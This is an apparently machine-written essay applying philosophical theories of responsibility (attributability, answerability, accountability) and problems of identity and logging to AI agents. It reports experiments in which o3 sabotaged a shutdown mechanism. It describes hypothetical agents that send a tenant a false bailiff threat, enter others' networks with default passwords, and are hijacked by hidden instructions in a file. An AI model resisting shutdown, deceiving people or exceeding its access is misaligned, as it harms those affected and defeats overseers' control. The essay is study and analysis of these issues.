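# What kind of responsibility an AI model could bear, and what that implies for oversight

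## The three kinds of responsibility

Moral responsibility is the relation between someone and their conduct that makes praise or blame fitting. It differs from causing something. A small child can cause an accident, and an adult can flip a switch that sets off an explosion nobody had reason to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, knowing the cause in such cases does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Since the 1990s, a number of philosophers have argued that moral responsibility comes in several kinds, so that a person can bear one and lack another. They developed the idea for human beings, including people with psychopathy, autism or dementia. It is now also relevant to AI models, which send messages, move money and edit files on people's behalf, and sometimes do harm in the process.

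In a hypothetical case, a property company gives an AI system access to its tenants' files and an email account, and instructs it to reduce rent arrears. One tenant is three weeks behind because she has been in hospital, as noted in her file. The system emails her that bailiffs will come on Friday, though no court has ordered this. She borrows the money at a very high interest rate, pays, and later complains. Whoever handles the complaint will ask what the company did, but will also have three questions about the system. The first is whether the email shows what the system is like, such as a readiness to deceive to meet a target, or was a fluke. The second is whether the system can explain why it threatened her when it could have offered a payment plan. The third is whether anyone can hold it to account, as the tenant might hold a human rent collector to account by being furious with him.

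These questions need more precise terms than "the system". A *model* is a particular version of a set of trained weights, the numbers fixed by training, and many users run it at once. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. In the rent case, one instance wrote to the tenant while other instances of the same model were presumably doing unrelated work. In AI, an *agent* is a model joined to tools, instructions and sometimes memory so that it can act. Here, the tools are the email account and the tenants' files. Philosophers use "agent" for anything that acts, especially people. The *developer* is the organisation that trains and releases the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in a product or service, here the property company.

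Real arrangements often involve more parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, distinguishes four groups: providers, who supply the weights and decide on release; integrators, who build the prompts, tools and interfaces; deployers; and overseers. According to the review, providers keep changing weights and standing instructions after release, while deployers change the prompts and the documents that the model draws on. The system an inspector examines may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

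### Watson's two faces

The division into kinds grew out of a disagreement between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Several writers, including Watson, had held that people are responsible for the acts that express their real selves. Some located the real self in a person's higher-order desires, others in what the person cares about or judges best. Wolf objected in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that this gives people only a shallow sort of responsibility. As David Shoemaker retells her point in *Responsibility* (2020), criticising someone for a bad act would then be like criticising a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes, in that it identifies the source of the trouble without yet blaming anybody.

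Wolf also worried about where real selves come from. In her best-known example, JoJo grows up as the son of an evil dictator and becomes a sadist like his father. He has exactly the desires he wants to have, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Wolf argued that it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible for what he does.

Watson granted part of this in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He called one kind of responsibility *attributability*: an act expresses what an agent cares about or is committed to, and so reflects on the agent's character. As Levy summarizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is responsible in this sense if her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. We respond to this kind of responsibility with judgements of virtue and vice, such as calling someone generous, cowardly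 or cruel. Watson called these judgements "aretaic", from the Greek word for excellence, and denied that they resemble remarks about an axle. A person's values are a large part of who she is, so criticism of them goes about as deep as criticism can.

The other face is *accountability*, the kind of responsibility that makes it fitting to resent, blame or sanction an agent for showing others poor regard. People demand certain conduct of one another and respond harshly when they do not get it. Harsh treatment raises a question of fairness that a judgement of character does not. Watson's principle, which The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008) quotes from the essay, is that sanctions are unfair to people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. So Watson could call a man cruel and still hesitate to hold him accountable, if a squalid childhood had made it overwhelmingly hard for him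 to learn respect for the standards he broke.

### Shoemaker's three kinds

Shoemaker arrived at his own division through P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which drew attention to the *reactive attitudes*. These are responses, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, to the good or ill will that others show. If a stranger steps on your foot, you resent it, but the resentment goes away if you learn that somebody pushed him, because you were responding to the quality of his will. Shoemaker noticed that "quality of will" is ambiguous. It can mean the quality of a person's character, judgement or regard for others, and each calls on a different capacity. He proposed the threefold scheme in "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011) and developed it in a book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015).

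| Kind | What others assess | Capacity required | Fitting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Cares (emotional dispositions) and commitments (evaluative stances) | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | Judgement | Weighing the reasons for one act against the reasons for another | Pride, regret; from others, approval and disapproval |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Empathy, in the sense of taking other people's interests as reasons or feeling with them | Gratitude, anger |

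Attributability has the weakest requirements of the three. Matthew Talbert (2016) explains in his review of the book *Responsibility from the Margins* that the agent need not be able to recognise the force of moral considerations. But the act must come from something the agent cares about or stands for. Merely compulsive behaviour does not meet this condition, and animals and very young children may lack the kind of character an act would have to express.

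*Answerability*, the addition to Watson's pair, is the kind of responsibility that makes it fitting to ask an agent for the reasons behind its judgement. Talbert stresses that, in the book, this requires more than seeing something in favour of what one did. The agent must also be able to answer "why this rather than that?", and so must be capable of seeing the considerations on the other side as reasons. In the rent letter case, if the AI agent could not treat a hospital stay as a reason for leniency, it never judged the threat to be better than the payment plan, because it was considering only one option. Regret has a similar requirement, since it makes sense only for someone who might have chosen differently.

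For Shoemaker, accountability centres on a particular kind of anger that responds to slights. Through it, the angry person demands that the other take up her point of view and acknowledge what he has done to her. This demand makes sense only if he could understand and meet it. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, another review of the book, Ben Abelson writes that the agent must be able to recognise that other people have interests, and that those interests are reasons bearing on how to act.

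Watson made attributability a precondition of accountability, but Shoemaker holds that no kind of responsibility requires any other. A man may snub a friend on a whim, which shows poor regard for the friend but reveals nothing about the man's character. According to the account Talbert reports, some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor at comparing moral reasons but can feel what they have done to someone, so anger at them can be appropriate even though criticism of their judgement is not. The reverse may be true of people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum.

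### The psychopath as test case

The psychopath is the standard example of an agent who bears one kind of responsibility without another. Suppose a psychopath swindles an elderly neighbour out of her savings and enjoys her distress. His cruelty expresses what he stably cares about, so disdain for him is appropriate. But his ability to see anything about her point of view as a reason is seriously impaired, so he can't take up an angry demand that he acknowledge what he did to her. In Abelson's summary of the book, psychopaths are therefore fully responsible in the attributability sense but not accountable. A psychopath is also answerable to some degree, because he can weigh many considerations, such as whether a fraud will make money. But where the reasons he missed were other people's interests, disapproval of his judgement is also inappropriate.

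Some experimental evidence supports the claim about missing reasons. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments in which Sinnott-Armstrong's team scored prisoners for psychopathy, then gave them a priming task, which measures whether a briefly shown word influences the next response. Among prisoners low in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs such as "murder" automatically triggered negative responses. This effect was much weaker or absent among those high in psychopathy, although words for bad things that are not moral wrongs still triggered negative responses in them. The effects occur in under a second, which makes them hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and he favours secure confinement and treatment over punishment.

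The step from a missing reflex to missing appreciation is his own proposal. He offers it because the law often excuses people who cannot appreciate that their conduct is wrong, but leaves "appreciate" vague. Someone could accept the laboratory result and still hold that understanding wrongness without feeling it is enough. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust fluent moral talk as evidence of appreciation.

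Talbert doubts the other half of the argument, that anger is inappropriate when it cannot get through to its target. People are angry at the dead, and at committed torturers or Mafiosi whom they do not expect to listen. He suggests that one kind of anger may simply be a response to unjustifiable cruelty from another intelligent being, whether or not that being could take part in a moral conversation. If he is right, the psychopath is open to more blame than Shoemaker allows, though the case would still separate disdain from the kind of anger that seeks acknowledgement.

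### Smith's objection

Angela Smith (2012) rejects the scheme and argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's article of the same main title, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are responsible for an act or attitude if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgements, which are their often unreflective views about what counts as a reason for what. Being responsible means being open, in principle, to a demand for justification. People aren't responsible for their height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not for a justification.

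Shoemaker describes cases where an attitude reflects on a person even though it makes no sense to ask her to justify it. In one, a man fears spiders though he sincerely believes they are harmless. He has no justification for holding both attitudes, yet people criticize him as irrational. In another, a mother still cares for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her care is central to who she is, but Shoemaker thinks no reason supports it, so asking her to justify it is pointless.

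Smith answers that the man is responsible for his irrationality because he is responsible for the fear and for the belief. His irrationality is nothing more than the two together, just as a racist's racism is nothing more than his contempt and his refusals to hire. She thinks the mother's care does rest on reasons, which come from a shared history. A woman who gave the same boy up for adoption at birth would probably not feel it. Smith admits that this second reply is unsatisfying, because she sees no way to prove either that every care rests on a judgement or that some do not.

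In her stronger argument, Smith accepts the cases and asks why they should count as *responsibility*. In the 2011 article, a trait was attributable to a person if it was central to her motives and helped explain her attitudes where norms are at stake. Obsessive-compulsive disorder meets that definition. It can keep someone from leaving the house and ruin her friendships, and others arrange their dealings with her around it. Yet most people do not hold her responsible for it. Someone who calls Joe a coward for never visiting an injured friend will take the word back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. Smith infers that words like "coward" presuppose that the person could answer for the attitude.

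This is a strong objection to a test based only on what explains behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the 2015 version, which ties attributability to cares and commitments and excludes mere compulsion. Smith faces a similar problem. The fears of someone with the disorder look like mistaken judgements, and she can only sketch how she would show that the rational connection is missing.

Shoemaker and Smith disagree about accountability, and both discuss two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, on every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker saw two kinds of responsibility here, answerability in the first story and accountability in the second. Smith thinks George is answerable in both, though the affairs are a much graver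 failure. She retells the first story so that Martha finally snaps at George about the carnations and openly resents him. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so it would be odd if he had gone from being answerable to being accountable. Smith places disappointment, resentment and reproach on one continuum.

Graham Hubbs's *Answerability without Answers* (2013) strengthens the defence of her view at its weakest point, the case of the mother. Shoemaker had assumed that it is senseless to demand reasons from someone who cannot give any. Hubbs borrows a reply from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that the question "Why?" can apply even when the answer is that there is no reason. A petty thief who is asked why he stole may say "I just felt like it." He gives no justification, but he accepts that the question applies to him. A man who unknowingly pumps poisoned water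 into a house, however, can reject the question because he did not know that he was pumping poison.

Hubbs adds that people who ask "Why?" may want information, or they may want the other person to defend what he did or disavow it. The thief can admit that the theft was wrong even though he cannot undo it, and the mother can admit that her care is unjustified even though she cannot stop caring. Both are therefore answerable even if they have no justification to offer. A puppy that destroys a couch is not answerable, because a dog is not the kind of being that justifies anything.

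Shoemaker has since insisted that the issue is more than terminological, because people excluded from the community of responsible agents also tend to lose recognition, respect and ordinary emotional engagement. He wants to keep psychologically impaired people in that community in whatever respects they qualify.

### A model with dispositions and no reasons to give

Testing might show that the model behind the rent letter makes false threats in a good share of similar tasks, and that the explanations it gives when asked why don't consistently match what drove its output. Such a model would have dispositions but be unable to give its reasons.

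Under the threefold scheme, the letter could still be attributable to the model, and we could seriously call the model "deceitful". But this would require more than a frequent tendency to threaten, since even a thermostat has stable dispositions. The tendency would have to amount to something like a care or a commitment. The argument over obsessive-compulsive disorder gives us reason not to infer a care or commitment merely because a tendency explains a lot of behaviour.

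On Smith's view, the model's responsibility depends on why it cannot give its reasons. Smith requires that an agent had reasons and can reasonably be expected to defend them, but not that it remembers them or consciously reflected on them. If something in the model's processing amounted to giving the arrears target priority over the tenant's trouble, a garbled account afterwards is no excuse. If nothing of that sort took place, the model is not responsible in any sense, and calling it deceitful only describes a fault, as calling an axle noisy does.

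The single-kind view is therefore more lenient than the threefold scheme towards a model that makes no judgements, but could be harsher towards one that does. On Smith's continuum, a model that qualified as answerable would also be open to resentment and reproach. Under the threefold scheme, that would depend separately on whether the model had any capacity for empathy.

Hubbs's thief complicates the question, because a model asked about the letter can readily write that it should not have sent it. From a person, those words would be a disavowal. The contrast with the puppy does not settle whether they are also a disavowal from a model, because the puppy fails by being unable to justify anything, while a language model can write many justifications. Sinnott-Armstrong's prisoners suggest caution about taking the model's words at face value.

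On either theory, the complaint handler should first test for the disposition, because it would put the next tenant at risk whatever its moral standing. The theories differ over what a positive finding would be. For Shoemaker, it might be a fault in an agent. For Smith, if no judgement lay behind the letter, it is a defect in a product, and any blame belongs to people. If no person meets the conditions for blame either, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

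### Accountability to a forum

Lawyers, regulators and political scientists mean something else by accountability. Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This *institutional accountability* differs from moral accountability in almost every respect. The actor can be an organisation, nobody has to resent anyone, and the definition doesn't mention empathy or ill will. Moral accountability also needs no forum, since you can be angry with a friend who slights you without following any procedure.

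Bovens included the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability, although some scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. He did so because it distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes give rewards. Bad publicity can count as a consequence. Because handing over information is not enough, he also denied that transparency is accountability. A company could publish every email its AI agent sends and still be accountable to nobody, if no particular body can question the company about them.

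Chaturvedi and colleagues apply the actor-forum definition to language models, and report that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a traceable record of how an output was produced, and a defined route to correction and redress. In the rent case, the property company can already be the actor. An ombudsman could ask it why it gave an AI agent that target and that email account, and could press it to repay the tenant's loan, without first deciding whether the model has a character or could deserve the tenant's anger. The model itself could be the actor only if it could owe an explanation and face consequences, and it is in doubt whether any machine can face consequences.

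## Identifying which AI acted

Anyone who wants to blame the AI for the bailiff threat in the rent case has to know what "the AI" refers to. The question rarely arises for a human rent collector, who still has the same body and much the same memories and habits when he answers for a letter a month after writing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, judging responsibility depends on this kind of link, because we need to know whether the agent we blame is part of the same unit as the agent who acted. Even for humans, there are several possible units, including the living organism, the person whose memories and intentions form overlapping chains over a lifetime, and a shorter-lived self with strong psychological connections throughout. These normally stay together over a month, but the parts of an AI system can separate within seconds of sending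 an email.

### The candidates

The weights are the easiest candidate to find, since the developer has the file. They remain unchanged after the rent letter is written, and every copy is exact. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates for owning an AI's mental states, if it has any. It reports three objections to the weights from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. While one instance threatens the tenant, another with the same weights might be writing a patient, generous letter for a different landlord.

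Hardware is no better a way to identify which AI acted, because a provider may process one conversation in New York, then Texas, then California, and a single chip serves many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the instance, meaning the model's run through one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that an instance is unified enough to count as someone. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, running through its weights once for each. In Birch's view, only the transcript and the shared weights connect one run to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every token, in the KV cache, and uses them at each later step. At the 101st token, these results give Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some links carry something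 like a plan. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line towards that word.

The rabbit example shows that something about a coming action can survive from step to step, though the number of links doesn't determine how much connection one agent needs. Moving the conversation to another server makes little difference, because the provider usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript and the same weights produce almost the same internal state. But if a different model takes over partway through, it can't use the old cache, so it builds its own and may aim for a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation involves two minds in succession. Chalmers instead ties the interlocutor to the conversation's thread of memory, which can survive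 a change of model. If one model had decided to frighten the tenant and a second had written the email, the threat would be the work of one agent on Chalmers's view and two on Beckmann and Butlin's.

The persona is the character the model presents, such as the helpful assistant in a chat product. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author. The model learns to simulate many characters in early training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. The paper leaves open whether there is any agency outside the Assistant. A persona can outlast a conversation, because other instances take it up, and it can end partway through one, if a manipulative prompt pushes the instance into a different character. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) argues that the same character can occur in different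 bearers. Another model, or a human parodist, can write in a way that regular users recognise as Claude's. So the complaint handler could learn little from the rent letter's style about what wrote it.

Tools and instructions turn a model into an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, adds credentials to this list and, for some agents, a file that describes the agent's values and goals. The deployer can alter all of these without changing the model's weights, and an attacker can tamper with the instructions or steal the credentials.

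Agents also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which do part of a task and often disappear when it is complete, from copies that continue in their own workflows. Suppose one sub-agent had read the tenant's file, another had drafted the letter without seeing the hospital note, and another had sent it. The threat might then be attributed to the group but not to any single sub-agent.

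| Candidate | What lasts after the act | What others can copy | What ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, until the developer deletes it | All of it, exactly | Nothing |
| Instance | The transcript, if someone keeps it | The transcript, and from it nearly the same internal state | The run and its working state |
| Persona | A character that other instances can take up | The character, sometimes even with a different model | One appearance of it |
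| Agent with tools and memory | Instructions, saved memory and credentials | All three | Its access, if the deployer withdraws it |
| Group of agents | Shared files and any surviving members | Any member, or the whole arrangement | The cooperation, and often the sub-agents |

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) splits identifying AIs into two legal problems. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person or organisation behind it, much as "know your customer" rules make banks link transactions to identifiable people. *Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law could direct consequences at the agent itself.

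Some legal scholars would consider thin identity enough. Jack Balkin holds that the key question for law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues, who quote him, respond with the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could act only against Wal-Mart. The employee knows his own plans and can simply not carry them out, while his managers may have had no way of finding out. They expect people who use AI agents to be in the managers' position quite often. Their argument assumes that an AI agent has goals of its own and changes course when a penalty threatens them. Anyone who doubts that has less use for thick identity, but still needs thin identity to find the people behind the agent.

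Establishing thin identity is already difficult. People who risk liability prefer agents that are hard to trace, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company. Still, an investigator with complete records could trace an agent to a name. Those records aren't enough to establish thick identity, because the investigator has to work out where one set of goals stops and another begins.

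Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to identify which AI acted. Agents work in swarms, and the swarms can mix models from different companies. Updates can gradually replace an agent's weights, instructions and context until nothing of the original is left. Some instances exist for minutes and others for years. A copy may take only the weights, or also the instructions and the whole conversation, and then diverge from the original. Nobody can reliably determine an agent's goals from its weights, so investigators must infer them from behaviour. But two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

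To show why a mistake would matter, they describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are instead satisfied whenever either of them succeeds, the problem is worse, because Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and leave her free to continue. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although their bodies are the same in both.

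There is a little evidence on which version fits AI models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take these results to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The support is thin because a warning about the only copy also makes the shutdown sound more serious, and the models may have reacted to that.

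### Counting the actors in a home network

The main example in *How to Count AIs* takes place in 2030. A Claude agent offers to speed up a householder's slow internet connection, and the householder accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult an analysis service built on OpenAI's GPT-7. A cluster of small agents built on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, examines the router and nearby access points, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the rest. After twenty minutes Alexa announces that connectivity can improve by 60 per cent, and the householder declines to look at the details.

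Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. The house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because one or more of the AIs found weak points and entered default passwords. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with AIs of its own. Something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

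| Counting by | Number of actors | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three that the story names: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen | The models behind Alexa and MeshBoost |
| Instance | Eighteen Claudes and at least half a dozen others | The size of the Qwen cluster; whether the unclaimed Claude is one of the eighteen |
| Human principal | One, if everything ran for the householder; at least four, if the firms behind the three services count | Who sent the unclaimed Claude |
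| Shared goal | One, if all of them only wanted a faster connection; otherwise anything up to the number of instances | Whether any of them had another aim |

Arbel and colleagues then suppose that the real wrongdoer was a single user who had stripped the safeguards from one instance of GPT-7. That instance started fifteen Qwen agents, and they laid a trap that caught an innocent Claude instance. The trap involved three sets of weights, seventeen instances, two principals and two goals. The GPT-7 instance and the Qwen agents were on the same side, although different companies built their models. If the Claude instance that authorised the route was the innocent one, a regulator who sanctioned it, or Claude models in general, would punish the wrong side.

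In this version, the agents' goals match those of their principals. If one of the householder's own agents had instead pursued something the householder never asked for, thin identity would trace the break-in to a person who had little to do with it. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity as well because of cases like this.

### What each kind of responsibility loses

The disappearance of an instance affects attributability least. If the rent letter came from a disposition to threaten people, that disposition may belong to the weights, which the developer can still test next month. However, Beckmann and Butlin also consider the view that the real unit is a persona within a model, spread over all the conversations in which it appears. A tester who never brings that persona out might find nothing wrong with the weights.

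Answerability depends on things that don't last as long. The considerations for and against the threat, such as the arrears target and the hospital note, were in one instance's context. A fresh instance of the same model can suggest why someone might have written the letter, but it did not weigh those considerations at the time. Beckmann and Butlin's point about rebuilding the cache offers a partial remedy. With the full transcript and the same weights, an engineer could recreate nearly the same internal state and question it. This is no longer possible once the deployer has deleted the transcript or the developer has retired the model.

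Accountability is the hardest to apply, because a sanction comes after the act and needs a target. The Qwen agents no longer exist, so nobody can punish them. Retraining the weights would alter every future instance, including those that would never have threatened anybody. Cancelling the agent's identifier may achieve little because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, a new instance can get a new identifier and commit the same crime again. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes several defences against this, including linking each AI identity to a human operator where there is one, attaching a substantial financial stake to the identity, and automatically detecting sanctioned agents that hide their identity.

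Some philosophers would deny that the bearer of responsibility has to persist at all. Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that people can be morally responsible for an action without having performed it. He thinks that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be responsible for most or all of our past actions. On that view, a later instance couldn't excuse itself merely by pointing out that another one wrote the letter. But Sebo is writing about human lives, which unfold in a single sequence, while instances of a model run side by side and most have no connection with the tenant. His argument extends more easily to later turns in the same conversation than to an instance helping a stranger with a recipe.

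### Memory and long-running agents

These points apply most clearly to chatbots that forget everything between sessions. Agents can now keep memories between sessions, and Otsuka and colleagues note that their tasks can run for hours or days. A rent agent with saved notes could look up the tenant a month later and find both the hospital stay and its own plan for the letter. Such an agent has about as much continuity as a clerk with a good diary, so the complaint handler would have something to question.

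However, memory is easy to copy, and copying raises a problem that philosophers study through the thought experiment of *fission*. Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon who transplants half of a man's brain into each of his two brothers, so that both wake up with the man's memories, intentions and character. The man can't be identical with both, since they are two people, and there is no good reason to pick one. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than psychological continuity, which can branch. Other philosophers disagree and say that two people were there all along.

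Suppose the property company copies its rent agent, including its notes, to a second office. Both agents then have notes that call the letter to the tenant "my" letter. Both are responsible for the threat if continuity is enough for responsibility, but neither is if responsibility requires a unique successor. In the first case, a sanction on one agent would not affect the other.

Updates cause the opposite problem. The company can give the old notes to a new model, and the agent will then remember a letter that its current weights might never have produced. Long-running agents also keep creating short-lived helpers. Better memory would solve the problem for a single agent that nobody copies or updates, but not for most of the AIs in the home network.

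### Identifiers and logs

Engineers are approaching the matter from the side of computer security. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an identifier can cover:

- The model, through a digital fingerprint of its weights.
- The agent, through a published "agent card" that lists its name, skills and contact point.
- The running process, through a short-lived certificate that a system such as SPIFFE issues after checking the process.
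- The delegated authority, through a token that can name both the user and the agent acting for that user.

Logs can then record what each agent did, with each entry mathematically linked to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. With all of these in place, the complaint handler could learn which process emailed the tenant, which model it ran on, and who gave permission.

Few organisations are close to this. Block, a payments company, runs a full set of such credentials in production, but according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues gathered in April 2026, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys, so a log may show only that one of several agents acted. In a survey by the software company Gravitee, organisations expressed 82 per cent confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average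 they monitored or secured only 47.1 per cent of them. Agents can also create further agents without any registration or record of the legal authority under which they act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* observed in November 2026, whereas a company has to register a subsidiary.

Existing tokens work well when a user authorises one agent, but when that agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action. A draft internet standard addresses such chains, but in April its security section still read "TODO Security". Watermarks help trace AI-generated content but are no substitute for proof of who authorised an action. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairly simple manipulation can remove or forge them.

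Better engineering could close many of these gaps, especially for thin identity. Thick identity would still be out of reach, because current credentials authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the container, not the content. If hidden instructions in a tenant's file took over the rent agent, the agent's certificate would still be valid. Hundreds of instances can also present the same credential. Special hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, which makes cloning harder, but people can copy the environment too. To get around this problem, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. They hope that AIs with the same goals would end up in the same corporation.

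In the rent letter case, a good log might show that two instances with the same weights and instructions threatened two different tenants on the same afternoon. To decide whether one fault caused both threats or they were unrelated accidents, the complaint handler would have to run the model again on similar cases.

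## Judging whether the act reflects the model's own dispositions

The false threat in the email to the tenant could have several causes. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the model might hardly ever write such an email again. The property company may have told the agent to mention bailiffs. A clerk may have entered a court order in the wrong tenant's file, in which case the agent passed on a falsehood without deceiving anybody. Or the model may be disposed to frighten people with false claims when it has a target to meet. The email would be attributable to the model, as a cruel act is to a cruel person, only in this last case.

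An act is attributable to a model only if a stable *evaluative* tendency produced it, meaning one that varies with what is at stake. Such a tendency gets stronger when the target is hard to reach and weaker when a payment plan would bring in the same money, as it would in a person who put the target ahead of honesty. A verbal habit does not meet this requirement, even if it is stable. A model might write "bailiffs" after "arrears" because the two words often appear together in its training text, and it might then do so even in a letter congratulating a tenant on clearing her debt.

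### Sampling, meaning and consciousness

Some philosophical arguments, if correct, would settle whether a model can be responsible before any testing. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. In his view, responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments that it can justify or repudiate. The agent must be able to take its acts as its own, and its mental states must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that they are about something for the agent itself. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls this *derived intentionality* and thinks language models have no other kind.

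Keshet's title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The rule may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random from the most likely few. With random draws, the same prompt can lead to a threat in one run and a payment plan in another. Keshet denies that the model has chosen between them, because randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author.

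Random sampling is a good reason not to read character into a single email. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a pattern, because a model that threatens tenants in 62 runs out of 100 differs in a lasting way from one that does so in 2, even though both sample. Keshet's conclusion also covers a model that always takes the most likely token, where chance plays no part, so his argument depends mostly on his claim about derived intentionality. He supports that claim partly by describing how models learn to predict human text, and he writes that sampling plays no role in training. That is true of the early stage, but in later reinforcement learning a model samples its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Word statistics are therefore an incomplete account of what shapes the model's behaviour, though this doesn't prove that anything has meaning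 for the model.

Keshet also considers the functionalist reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that the system's states mean anything to it. It is hard to see what experiment could decide that, but another of his replies is easier to test. Models write sophisticated moral arguments, but he says a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in the next, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

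Many other sceptics rely on the claim that models feel nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that sets out to build a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except felt experience. She argues that the team could succeed, and goes through four capacities:

- **Action** requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and none of these has to feel like anything. A traveller can rely on her belief that Switzerland is a country without any experience of believing it.
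- **Moral concepts** include pain, but the third-person concept is enough. It is the one we use when somebody else is hurt.
- **Responding to moral reasons** means noticing what matters morally, counting it for or against an act, and deciding differently if the reasons had been different.
- **Moral understanding** means being able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and to extend them to similar cases.

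Semler concludes that anyone who still requires consciousness has to say what the robot is missing. She admits that the claim about understanding is partly speculative, because no such robot exists, and that simple chatbots do not qualify. She also expects objections from defenders of emotion-centred theories of responsibility, such as Shoemaker's.

On Shoemaker's scheme, either emotional cares or evaluative commitments can make an act attributable to an agent. Semler's argument does little to show that a model without feelings could care about anything, but it leaves open whether it could have evaluative commitments. To judge whether the rent letter is attributable to the model, a complaint handler would therefore need some way to tell whether the model has such commitments.

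### Commitments that survive obstacles

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes looking for commitments in behaviour. He does not expect anyone to read beliefs or desires out of a neural network soon, since existing techniques can fail when a tester merely negates a sentence. His test starts from the idea of *resource-rationality*. Every system has constraints, which are material facts that limit its performance, such as a small memory, hunger, or a misleading sentence in the prompt. A system is resource-rational if no strategy available under those constraints would serve the goal better than the one it uses.

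The *meta-reflective capacity* is the ability to remain resource-rational when somebody changes the constraints. A system with this capacity finds another way when its usual one is blocked, and uses new means when they appear. Fleig-Goldstein holds that having this capacity towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to it. The goal can be bad, so a model could be committed to collecting rent by any means.

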